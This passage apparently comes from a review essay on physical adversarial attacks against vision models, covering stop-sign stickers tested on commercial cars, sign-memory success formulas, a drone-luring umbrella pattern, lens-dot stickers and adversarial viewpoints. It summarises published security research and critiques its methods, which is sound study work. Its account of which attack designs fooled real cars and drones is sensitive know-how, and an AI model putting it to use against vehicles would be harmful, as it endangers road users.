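Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car. Earlier attacks using EOT sampled the sign's size in the picture evenly across a range, but a moving car sees a small sign in most frames. The sign's size in the picture is proportional to 1 divided by its distance, so it doubles as the car goes from 40 metres to 20, and doubles again from 20 to 10. The second doubling takes half as much driving but covers twice as wide a range of sizes in pixels. The number of frames at a given size *s* therefore falls in proportion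 to 1/*s*², and even sampling wastes much of the search on close views.

They also restricted the distances. Once the car is inside its minimum braking distance, it can't stop in time whatever the detector outputs, so a successful attack there doesn't help an attacker who wants a violation. Beyond the distance at which the detector can find a clean sign, it would miss the sign even without an attack.

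With either change alone, the car failed to stop in 20% to 30% of runs, up from zero. With both, it failed to stop in about 70%. These averages leave out speeds at which the car failed to stop even for a clean sign. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 worked in all ten runs at 35 miles an hour and eight at 30, but in only one at 25, even after an extra adjustment. A slower car needs less room to brake, so the attack has to keep working closer to the sign, where it was weakest.

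Wang and colleagues found that the redesigned attack also worked with other trackers, including one that keeps a lost object for 40 frames. On average, the car ran the sign in about 98% of these trials, compared with 18% for the original attack. In a separate test with a patterned T-shirt from earlier work, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of trials with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. An attack designed only to succeed on individual frames can therefore sometimes affect the whole system, particularly at higher speeds.

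All this work was white-box, and the car was simulated. The simulator also treated each frame's detection as an independent draw, while real misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike. A run of misses makes a tracker drop a sign, so the simulation may have somewhat understated the original attacks' effect on the system.

### Three attacks on four cars

Much the same team then tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four cars from popular brands, all from model years 2023 or 2024, and tested whether existing attacks could hide signs from them. They listed five models, one of them a decoy, and did not reveal which four they had used. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both.

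Wang and colleagues used the same three attacks as in the simulation. Because the manufacturers keep their models secret, the researchers built the altered signs on two public models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. The four cars had five functions to attack, two that read stop signs and three that read a 25-mile-an-hour limit, which made 30 combinations of attack, public model and function. None of the original groups had published code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with help from their inventors. On the original test set-ups, the rebuilt versions scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

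The researchers ran the tests on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, keeping the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. They drove at 5 miles an hour, the limit on the roof, and started each run beyond the distance at which the car could detect a clean sign, roughly 50 metres. They made three runs for each combination and judged success by what the car's display would show the driver. These cars display a speed limit only as they pass the sign, so an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if no limit appeared then. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the display had not shown one by the time the car passed.

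Every car read the clean signs in every run. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs and the other 28 never did, a success rate of 6.67%. The two that succeeded were Eykholt and colleagues' attack built on Faster R-CNN and Zhao and colleagues' attack built on YOLOv5, each against the stop-sign function of the car that reads both kinds of sign. Jia and colleagues had reported fooling a commercial car, but their attack failed on all four cars tested.

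The three original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%. Part of the gap arises because those older figures are per-frame rates on other academic models. The three runs of each combination always agreed, so the 90 runs amount to only 30 results. If those are independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, which is still far below 51.6%.

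One of the cars was more vulnerable than the average. Two of the six stop-sign designs defeated its stop-sign function every time. Wang and colleagues reported this to the manufacturer. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

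### Sign memory and what it does to success rates

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that some of the cars keep a sign in memory until they have driven past it, a design the researchers call spatial memorization. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most.

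A car with sign memory stores a sign after a single detection. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore prevent detection throughout the approach, whereas making a false sign appear takes only one detection. Suppose an attack fails in every frame of the first half of an approach and works in every frame of the second half. Its per-frame success rate is 50%, but it would always fail at hiding a sign and always succeed at making one appear.

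Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let *d* be the distance over which the car can detect a clean sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the shortest time it needs to store a sign. During *t* the car travels *v* × *t*, so the approach contains *m* = *d* ÷ (*v* × *t*) stretches, each long enough for the car to store the sign. If the attack succeeds in stretch *j* with probability *f*ⱼ, and the stretches are independent, then

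hiding succeeds with probability *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

With five stretches and a 50% chance in each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and appearing about 97%.

Experimenters measure success over ranges of distance that suit them, say *n* ranges of 5 metres, which seldom match the *m* stretches. The formula therefore raises each measured rate to the power *m*/*n*, so that the exponents add up to *m*.

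Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack on YOLOv2 shows how much difference the formula makes. The next table lists the rates at which the detector missed the altered sign and a clean sign, taken from the 2023 simulation study, where the nearest range began at 4 metres. At 25 miles an hour (11.2 metres a second), a 30-metre approach contains about 2.7 stretches of one second, the time needed to store a sign. Dividing that by the six ranges gives an exponent of about 0.45. The last column shows each rate raised to that power.

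| Distance | Clean sign missed | Altered sign missed | Factor in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m | 0% | 41.8% | 0.68 |
| 5 to 10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 0.36 |
| 10 to 15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 0.53 |
| 15 to 20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 0.83 |
| 20 to 25 m | 100% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 25 to 30 m | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Overall | mean 49.6% | mean 56.8% | product 0.105 |

The attack's average per-frame success rate is 56.8%, but its chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is about 10%. That chance, the product of the success rates at each range, is low mainly because the detector found the altered sign in nine frames out of ten between 5 and 10 metres. Beyond 10 metres, almost all of the apparent success comes from the detector's own failures, since it missed the clean sign at least as often. These failures distort the product less than the average. Dropping the two farthest ranges would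 cut the average to about 35% and leave the product unchanged, and a clean sign has a product of zero.

The result depends heavily on *t*, for which Wang and colleagues found only an upper bound. One second was the shortest display they tried, and it was always enough for the cars with sign memory. If half a second is enough, the 10% falls to about 1%. With *t* at one second, it rises to 20% at 35 miles an hour, because a faster car gets fewer chances. They averaged over three speeds and 20 values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and reported 6.6%. The printed formula gives closer to 5%, and their rule for stretches that straddle two ranges may explain the difference. On the same measure, Jia and colleagues' attack fell from 47.5% to 5.2%, and Zhao and colleagues' from 87.1% to 45.1%.

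Memory makes hiding a sign harder but doesn't rule it out, at least in theory. The stickers that the 2023 study redesigned for the whole approach hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 36%, 66% and 88% of frames in the three nearest ranges and in all frames beyond. With those rates, the same formula gives about 50% at 25 miles an hour and one second.

The formula's assumptions can make it overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. It treats the per-frame rate as the chance that a whole stretch passes without a detection. If a car stores a sign after detecting it in only a few frames, a pattern that fools the model in 90% of frames will still leave some detections in every second, and the formula's estimate will be too high. Success may also depend on things that stay the same throughout an approach, such as the light that day or how well the pattern suits the model. The stretches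 then tend to succeed or fail together, and the estimate will be too low.

### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang and colleagues say that sign memory may be one major reason for the low success rate. They report that the attacks had an average per-frame success of 39.1% on six academic models they were not built on, and that the formula cut this to 12.6%, not far from the 6.67% in real cars. The car results and the memory results fit together less neatly than this suggests.

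| Car | Sign | Sign memory | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

C1, the only car without sign memory, was never fooled, while the one car that was fooled has it. Something other than memory must have protected C1, probably that the attacks did not carry over to its model. That would also be enough to explain the results for C3 and C4.

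The shortest gap in the memory test was 20 seconds, so C1 may still keep a sign for a few seconds, as a tracker would. The scoring rule also made the test similar to attacking a system with memory, since an attack would fail if the stop sign appeared on the display at any point before the car passed. Hiding a sign from C1 may therefore have been nearly as hard as hiding it from the others.

The pattern of results is harder to reconcile with the formula, which multiplies independent chances. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, which gives it at least 13 chances to store a sign. An attack with moderate per-frame success would have almost no chance of getting through all of them three times in a row, so the two successful signs must have suppressed nearly every detection that C2 could have made. The formula also allows for combinations that work in one run out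 of three, but every combination worked in all of its runs or in none. This looks more like a fixed property of the pairing between a pattern and a model than the result of many independent chances to fail.

Transfer probably decided most of the 30 results, and memory would probably have blocked many attacks that partly transferred. The tests don't show how many such attacks there were. Parking each car at several distances from the altered signs and recording whether it ever registered them would distinguish the two explanations. Wang and colleagues could not explain why C2 was so vulnerable to an attack with a published transfer rate of only 18.9%.

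### Signs that appear, and drones that come closer

The formula also predicts that it should be easy to make products register something that isn't there. Zhao and colleagues designed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. When the attacker had the model's weights, the hiding attack looked about three times as effective on per-frame averages, but with memory taken into account, it succeeded 45.1% of the time and the appearing attack 87.6%. On models the attacks were not built for, the hiding attack succeeded 12.4% of the time and the appearing attack 64.2%.

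Tests on commercial cars fit this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, an attack meant to make cars register false signs. The researchers drove production cars past each sign ten times in ordinary conditions, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. The display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The test involved few vehicles, and displaying the wrong sign is a less serious failure than braking for it.

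Attacks have also fooled products that act on their own. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports an attack on drones that follow a chosen person or object by camera. The attacker holds up an umbrella with a pattern that draws the drone in. One pattern worked on three commercial drones. To check whether the umbrella's shape and darkness were responsible, the experimenters repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted. The attack lost much of its effect only when the umbrella pointed about 30 degrees away from the drone.

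A pattern optimised on a different tracking model, with similar brightness, fooled none of the three drones. As with the cars, success depended on whether the pattern suited a model that the attacker couldn't see. The drones' tracking and flight software did not protect them from the pattern that did suit them, which counts against the third view in its general form. Software around a model can compensate for intermittent errors, and sign memory is very good at compensating for missed detections. But an error that persists, or one that has to happen only once, can still affect the whole system.

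### Whether an attacker would bother

Another argument for the third view doesn't depend on how any product works. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether someone who wanted a self-driving car to miss a stop sign would use an adversarial example at all. The attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always prevents the model from reading the sign, from any angle and in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so designers have to make the car safe when a sign is missing, even if nobody attacks it.

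They made a similar point about Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames. If a guard is watching the door, a prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the camera is better than glasses that fool only the camera. If nobody is watching, the attacker doesn't need to look normal.

Gilmer and colleagues aimed this argument mainly at papers on defences against tiny changes to digital pictures. They gave examples of people who already attacked machine-learning systems. Pirates cropped films or re-filmed a television screen to get past copyright filters, and spammers drew images from scratch to get their advertisements past spam filters. These attackers made large, obvious changes, usually by hand, and did not have to keep an original picture nearly intact. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise found that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and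 that it was unclear how the usual assumptions about attackers apply to vision systems in use.

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, and the best reply builds on this point. A fallen stop sign affects every driver, and somebody is likely to report it, but an altered sign that people still read as a stop sign affects only cars that rely on a vulnerable model. It can stay up until someone works out why those cars keep missing it. This helps an attacker little if they want one quick crash, but a lot if they want to cause trouble for a particular make of car over weeks. However, the reply holds only if the attack works reliably on the targeted car, and in Wang and colleagues' tests only one of the four cars was vulnerable to such an attack.

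*FlyTrap* provides better evidence because it also tested a simple alternative, a black umbrella. The umbrella did nothing, while the optimised pattern worked. Optimisation can therefore achieve something that an everyday object of the same shape can't, though the pattern may not be the attacker's best option, since a net or a jammer might also work against a drone.

In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues applied the argument that attackers have simpler options to the work of security teams. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to build an adversarial example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection.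 It says this is because outsiders can neither read the weights of such systems nor query them freely, and because simple blind changes to the traffic are easier to make. The 2023 and 2026 papers are about network traffic, where attackers face different obstacles from someone using a printer and tape.

Lack of access to gradients is also weaker protection than it may seem. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best, but otherwise follows the same strategy as the gradient-based attack. Gradients make the search more efficient, but an attacker without them can make up for some of the difference with more trials. A physical attacker may not have to search at all, because once a researcher has found a pattern that works on a popular product, anyone with the file can print it.

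The real cases that Gilmer and colleagues documented involved filters for films and email, not optimised objects placed in front of a camera. The car and drone results come from researchers testing products. Actual misuse would be hard to record, because a car that misses a stop sign with stickers on it leaves much the same evidence as a car that misses a dirty one. Investigators would have to keep the sign and test it on the car's vision model to tell the two apart.

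## What physical constraints cost the attacker, and what the physical world adds

Wang and colleagues' road tests measured the combined effect of everything that can go wrong between a printed sign and a car's display. The older dispute is about individual limits, such as a moving camera, a small area or printable colours. The sceptics think such a limit can make an attack impossible, while the people who build attacks with EOT think it only forces the attacker to use a larger and more visible change.

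A simple count seems to favour the sceptics, because a patch leaves the attacker far fewer possible pictures. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers, and a digital attacker may change all of them. If each can move by up to 16 steps either way, the number of possible pictures has about 407,000 digits. A patch over 2% of the picture covers only about 5,364 of the numbers. Each of those can take any of 256 values, so the number of possible pictures has about 12,900 digits.

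Yet Karmon and colleagues' patches were about this size, and the ones built for a single picture and position usually worked. Bagley and colleagues' patches against a person detector stopped improving at about 1,000 blocks of colour, or some 3,000 colour values. A digital attacker evidently has far more freedom than most attacks need, so losing nearly all of it may weaken an attack only slightly. Success depends on how strongly the classifier responds to the changes that remain possible.

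### A toy model of the cost

The toy model below treats the classifier's score as linear, which real networks are not, but it lets us calculate exactly how much harder it is to make one change work in many views. Let δ be the list of changes to the object's colour values. In view *i*, the gradient *gᵢ* lists how strongly the attacker's score responds to each value. The change raises the score by *gᵢ*·δ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and the attack works in that view if the rise is at least *m*.

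Suppose that all the gradients have the same length *G* and that any two of them have the same cosine ρ (rho), which measures how closely their directions agree. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

For a single view, the shortest change that works points along the gradient and has length *m*/*G*. For *k* views, add up the *k* requirements and call the sum of the gradients *s*:

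*s*·δ ≥ *km*

Since *s*·δ can't exceed the length of *s* times the length of δ, the change must be at least *km*/|*s*| long. Multiplying *s* by itself gives *k* terms of *G*² and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of ρ*G*², so

|*s*|² = *kG*²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

and therefore

|δ| ≥ (*m*/*G*) × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ))

A change that points along *s* raises the score equally in every view and has exactly this length. The square root is therefore the factor by which the change must grow to work in *k* views instead of one.

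| Number of views | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 4.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 | 31.6 times | 4.4 times | 2.0 times |

If the gradients from different views have even a slightly positive cosine ρ with each other, the perturbation needed levels off at 1/√ρ times the single-view size as the attacker adds views. If the gradients are unrelated, it grows without limit. If two views have opposite gradients, the attack is impossible, because any change that raises the score in one view lowers it equally in the other. With more views, much milder disagreement can rule out the attack. For example, a hundred gradients add up to zero when every pair has a cosine of about −0.01, and then no change can raise the score in all hundred views.

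The same reasoning shows how much larger a change must be when it is confined to a small area. If the gradient is equally strong all over the picture, 2% of the values hold 2% of its squared length, which is about 14% of its length. A change confined to those values has to be about 7 times as long to have the same effect, and because it is spread over a fiftieth as many values, each one has to move 50 times as far.

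Each constraint multiplies the change an attack needs. Suppose an attack has to change each value by one colour step when it covers the whole picture and has to work in one view. In a 2% patch, it needs 50 steps. If it also has to work in 100 views with a cosine of 0.25, it needs about 98, which is still possible. With a cosine of zero, it needs 500, which is impossible because a colour value has a range of only 255. Two constraints that each only increase the change needed can therefore rule out an attack when they apply together. The attack fails abruptly, once the change exceeds the colour range.

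The toy model relies on gradients, which describe a network's response only to small changes, but a patch is a large change. If networks recognise large changes as patterns, as Lu, Sibai and Fabry guessed, a real attack could be easier than the model predicts. The model also requires success in every view, while most attackers need only a majority and can give up on the hardest views. Distant views have weaker gradients, because the object fills fewer pixels, so they are harder to attack than the model assumes.

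For solid objects, the formula can overstate how visible the attack has to be. The front and back of a turtle share no surface, so their gradients are unrelated and the total change has to be larger. But nobody sees both sides at once, so the turtle need not look more altered from either side.

The cosine also depends on the pattern. Moving one of Karmon and colleagues' single-position patches by one pixel made it useless, which suggests that for fine patterns even neighbouring views have almost unrelated gradients. Coarse patterns still line up after a small shift. An attacker who gives up fine detail that a printer or lens would lose therefore has a weaker attack in each view, but the gradients from different views probably agree more. This may be why Shrestha and colleagues' duller printable colours did not always weaken their decal, and why Bagley and colleagues' patches became stronger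 when they grouped the pixels into blocks.

### What experiments have measured

Athalye and colleagues came closest to measuring how much larger an attacker's changes must be to work under a wider range of conditions. The average change per pixel, measured in LAB colours, was 0.000056 for their flat pictures and 0.0059 for their simulated 3D objects, about 105 times as much.

Most of that factor can't be attributed to the extra views. In the toy model, making the perturbation 105 times larger would take more than 11,000 views with completely unrelated gradients. The two experiments also used different objects and ranges of transformations. The 3D objects could appear in any orientation, but only the flat pictures had to withstand camera noise.

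The researchers also used one fixed penalty for visible change on the flat pictures, but tried four on each 3D texture. They write that they kept the smallest one that still gave over 90% success on views held back for checking. A smaller penalty allows a larger change, so this rule, as described, would favour textures altered more than necessary. The comparison supports their remark that wider ranges generally need larger changes, but it doesn't establish how much larger.

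Most other experiments fix the pattern and measure how often it works. Lee and colleagues' flat patch rarely lured the robot arm from the steepest angles. Bagley and colleagues expected their patches to work best head-on and weaken steadily towards either side. The results roughly matched this, with exceptions, and the patches sometimes kept part of their effect even at steep angles, where they looked narrow and distorted. Neither experiment measured how much larger or bolder the pattern would have to be to restore full success at those angles, so neither can show whether steep angles prevent the attack or only require a stronger pattern.

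### Dots on the camera lens

An attack with very few free values gives a better idea of how little freedom an attacker can manage with. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, stuck a nearly transparent film with a few small printed dots over a camera's lens. A lens can't focus on something that close, so each dot appears in the picture as a faint, blurry spot:

new colour = (1 − α) × scene colour + α × dot colour

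Here α is the dot's opacity, which is highest at its centre and fades outwards. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot doesn't give the attacker finer detail, because the spot in the picture stays the same size and only gets fainter.

Li and colleagues started from dots they could print. They printed single dots, photographed the same scene with and without each one, and adjusted the formula until a simulated dot matched the photograph. After doing this for 50 dots, they fixed the size, opacity and softness, and kept the ten colours that most often made a classifier go wrong. They then had to choose only each dot's colour and its position on a 45 by 45 grid, which gives 20,250 options per dot. Their program tried all of them for one dot while holding the others still, moved on to the next dot, and repeated the cycle until the attack stopped improving. It then made small adjustments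 to the positions.

Six dots can be described by 18 numbers, compared with 5,364 for a patch covering 2% of the picture. Simulated dots on ImageNet pictures were enough to make a ResNet-50 classifier give the attacker's label to 31% of pictures on average, over 50 random pairs of true and false labels. The classifier's accuracy on the same classes fell from 74% to 42%.

For their keyboard attack, which aimed for the label "mouse", they also varied the number of dots. The success rate rose from 27.9% of pictures with one dot to 34.2% with five and 49.6% with ten, with no sign of levelling off. They stopped at six dots on the printed stickers to keep them inconspicuous, so this attack was limited mainly by what a person might notice.

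To measure how much the physical limits weaken the attack, the researchers ran it again with any colour, size and opacity allowed. A pattern meant to get street signs classified as projectors then worked on 83% of pictures, while printable six-dot patterns aimed at 50 other labels worked on 33% on average. The gap of about 50 percentage points is only a rough estimate of the loss, because it compares one example with an average. The unrestricted pattern was also much more opaque and had colours that nobody could print on clear film.

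The physical tests used printed stickers on a real camera. For each attack, Li and colleagues filmed one object from various angles and distances and classified 1,000 frames.

| Object | Attacker's label | Labelled correctly | Given the attacker's label | Given another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | mouse | 27.1% | 54.8% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard | space bar | 32.0% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| Street sign | guitar pick | 19.4% | 60.5% | 20.1% |
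| Street sign | envelope | 22.2% | 52.5% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug | candle | 33.0% | 42.7% | 24.3% |

The real stickers did better than the simulated ones, which had turned 36% of keyboards into mice and 34% of street signs into guitar picks. This is probably because each film shows a single object, while the ImageNet pictures show many, some of them harder to disguise, and not because the physical world helps the attack. The table also has no results for the same object filmed without a sticker. That matters most for "space bar", which is part of a keyboard and a label that a classifier might give to a close-up anyway. "Guitar pick" for a street sign is much harder to explain as an ordinary mistake.

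A sticker on the lens avoids one of the physical attacker's main problems, because it stays in the same place in the picture however the camera turns, and only the object's appearance changes. It also affects every object of the chosen class. But the attacker has to touch the camera, and Gilmer and colleagues' objection applies here too, since someone who can reach a lens can also cover it with paint. The sticker's advantage over paint is that anyone looking at the picture may mistake its dots for dust.

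### Ordinary objects in unusual positions

The physical world constrains attackers, but it also supplies pictures that fool classifiers without any adversarial pattern. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) kept the colours and shapes of 3D models fixed and changed only their pose, which takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation.

Alcorn and colleagues bought 3D models of 30 objects that a car might meet, such as buses and traffic lights. Inception v3 correctly labelled 83% of the pictures that showed the objects upright and from ordinary distances. When the poses were random, the median object got the right label in 3.09% of its pictures. The wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, but the classifier was usually less confident in them, with a typical probability of 0.21 compared with 0.41 for right answers. It also mislabelled real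 photographs of objects in odd positions, such as an overturned school bus.

The 3% figure depends heavily on which poses are included. The random positions ranged far beyond the distances of the ordinary views, and the correct answers were concentrated among objects close to the camera, so part of the failure is due to objects looking small. The experiment also gave unusual poses, such as a distant upside-down bus, the same weight as ordinary ones, such as a bus seen from the pavement.

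A second experiment started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees, and moving the object sideways by about two pixels could be enough. The starting poses were random, not standard front views, so many may already have been close to an error.

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took the 50 wrong labels that random poses had produced most often and searched for a pose that gave each one. Random search succeeded in 78% of attempts. A search that changed each pose number slightly and moved in whichever direction helped succeeded in 92%. An attacker can therefore get many chosen wrong labels by changing only the six numbers that set an object's pose, but the object's shape and colours limit which labels are possible.

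High transfer rates between models also mean less here than they would for a printed pattern. Of the poses that fooled Inception v3 with high confidence, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet, an older network, but AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of these objects anyway.

An attacker who wants to use a pose against a real camera has to hit the right angle, or find a whole region of angles that work. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for regions. They reconstructed each object from photographs as a small neural network, and then looked for a distribution *p* of camera viewpoints *v* that maximises

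E[loss(*f*(*R*(*v*)), *y*)] + *w* × *H*(*p*)

*R*(*v*) is the rendered view, *y* is the object's true label, and the loss is large when the classifier is wrong. The entropy *H* measures how spread out the viewpoints are, and *w* sets how much the entropy counts. Unlike EOT, this method leaves the object unchanged and searches for viewpoints. Computing gradients through the renderer would have taken over 300 gigabytes of memory for one picture, so Dong and colleagues used only the classifier's outputs, which means the attack doesn't need the classifier's weights.

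Their tests with different values of *w* are among the few direct measurements of how attack success changes with range. The third column gives the share of rendered views, drawn from the whole distribution, that ResNet-50 got wrong.

| Weight *w* | Spread of horizontal rotation (standard deviation) | Wrong across the distribution | Wrong at its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6° | 92.0% | 96% |
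| 0.001 | 15.7° | 90.6% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 22.2° | 88.9% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 23.9° | 77.0% | 92% |

Spreading the viewpoints almost five times as widely reduced the attack's effect by about 3 points. The last step reduced it by another 12, although the range hardly grew. At that setting the search probably gave too much weight to spread and too little to errors, since its results also got worse at the centre. At least up to about 20 degrees either way, a wide region of viewpoints that caused errors was nearly as easy to find as a narrow one.

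They then tested eight real objects, including a pineapple, a shoe and a keyboard, by filming each one from near the viewpoint the search had found. The classifier was wrong in 81% to 100% of frames for seven objects and in none for the eighth, an orange. Alcorn and colleagues had also found that ball-shaped objects were much easier to recognise from every side, presumably because turning a ball hardly changes its outline. Because the frames for each object come from one short film, the test gives closer to eight independent results than 800.

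ResNet-50 was wrong 54% of the time even when viewpoints were drawn at random from the range that Dong and colleagues allowed, with no search for bad ones. A test filmed from unusual angles therefore needs the unaltered object as a control.

An attacker who changes an object's pose doesn't have to print anything, so the colours are exactly right. The attack is less reliable when the camera moves. If the attacker tips over an object in front of a fixed camera, the camera keeps seeing it from an angle the model misreads. A camera in a passing car may leave a 20-degree range of such angles within seconds, so the attacker needs an object that the model misreads from nearly every side the car will see.

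### How well newer models cope with viewpoint

Dong and colleagues collected 10,000 adversarial views of 100 objects and tested 40 classifiers on them. Most of the classifiers scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on the collection, from a large transformer, was 49.85%. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, found that a single object can have several separate regions of bad viewpoints. They also reported that CLIP and BLIP, models trained on captioned pictures, did poorly on such views.

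Later evidence is more mixed. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on pictures of 51 objects, upright or rotated, with two names to choose from. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time were right 98.9% of the time. The best network trained only to classify pictures scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude also lost a lot of accuracy when objects were rotated, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%.

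Ollikka and colleagues chose about half of the rotated pictures because EfficientNet, a strong network, got them wrong, which biases the comparison against networks in general. On the other half, the best image classifier reached 82% accuracy, still well below people. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random rotations, compared with 97% in Alcorn and colleagues' test. Ollikka and colleagues varied rotation but not distance and tested a newer network, so the two figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better training.

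Gemini's score suggests that learning from flat pictures doesn't have to lead to failure on unusual poses. However, choosing between two names is easier than choosing among 1,000, and the objects had no background. People also did worse, approaching the networks' level, when they saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, so unusual poses are hard for them too when they have no time to think.

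Later tests have also found models that depend on viewpoint. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports that large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, handle some orientations and fail badly on others. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), accuracy fell as the viewpoints moved further apart, though much less for CLIP and the DINO family of image models than for some newer ones. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well models judge how far a task has progressed, and most did worse when the example and the test picture came from different viewpoints. This isn't object recognition, so the result is little evidence of whether the same models would misname a tilted sign.

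### Light and shadow

Ruan and colleagues list lighting and shadow, alongside rotation and distortion, among the natural changes that can mislead networks. A projector can only add to the light a surface already reflects, and a shadow can only reduce it, so each limits an attacker to changes in one direction. Neither leaves a trace on the object afterwards.

An attacker may control very few values. A triangular shadow is defined by six coordinates and a degree of darkness, about as many numbers as a pose. A projected image gives the attacker thousands of values, but sunlight washes it out, and its apparent shape on a curved surface changes as the camera moves.

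Changing the brightness of the whole scene is a much weaker attack. It rarely undid Kurakin and colleagues' altered pictures, and it didn't correct the classifier's errors on unusual poses in Alcorn and colleagues' tests. They rendered every object in bright, medium and dim light, and the median of the largest difference in accuracy between two light levels was 2.29 points. They took this to mean that light mattered little. The difference isn't small compared with an accuracy of about 3%, but accuracy stayed very low at every level. About 47% of each object's most frequent wrong labels were the same at all three levels, so the pose strongly influenced which error occurred. Uniform dimming doesn't test the effect of a sharp-edged shadow, which adds a shape to the object that a network may respond to.

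### A measurement that would settle the size of the loss

The missing measurement is how large a change the attacker needs as the range of conditions widens. An experimenter could take one classifier and a few dozen objects, set a target such as getting the attacker's label in 90% of unseen views, and find the smallest change that reaches it. The range would start at a single view and widen in steps, first in angle, then in distance, then in light. The experimenter would then add the limits on colour and area, one at a time and then together, since the toy model predicts that their effects on the required change multiply.

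If the curve flattened, wider viewing conditions would only make attacks larger by a fixed factor. If it kept rising until it reached the limit of the available colours, no object of that kind would work beyond some range of conditions. The same experiment could test the toy model's explanation by using Athalye and colleagues' renderer to compute the gradient on the object's surface for every pose, then comparing the gradients. An average cosine of 0.25 between them would predict a factor of about 2, and one of 0.01 a factor of about 10.

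Each point on the curve would still be an upper limit on the smallest change the attacker needs, because a better search might find a smaller one. Uesato and colleagues' experience with digital defences suggests running at least two very different searches and trusting the curve only where their results agree. Every point also needs two controls, the unaltered object and a random pattern of the same strength.

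Printing hundreds of patterns would be slow. Showing them on a screen, as Bagley and colleagues did, would be a quick way to test a range of cameras, angles and distances, and a smaller printed set could then measure the added effect of ink. Distance is the most urgent condition to test, because Athalye and colleagues hardly varied it, while the distance between a car and a stop sign fell by a factor of 11 in the approaches Wang and colleagues filmed.

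## Attacks on models the attacker has not seen, and on newer models

An attacker usually can't get a commercial product's weights. Athalye and colleagues' turtle and Eykholt and colleagues' stickers were white-box attacks, and a pattern that fools one network from every angle may do nothing to a network trained by someone else. When Wang and colleagues tried existing sign attacks on commercial cars, only 2 of 30 combinations hid the sign. Sceptics see not knowing the target model as a barrier separate from viewpoint and light. People who build attacks tend to treat the unknown model like unknown lighting, as another source of variation that the search for a pattern can average over.

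Guo and colleagues distinguish transfer between network designs, between tasks and between training datasets. A product may differ from the attacker's own model, the surrogate, in all three.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

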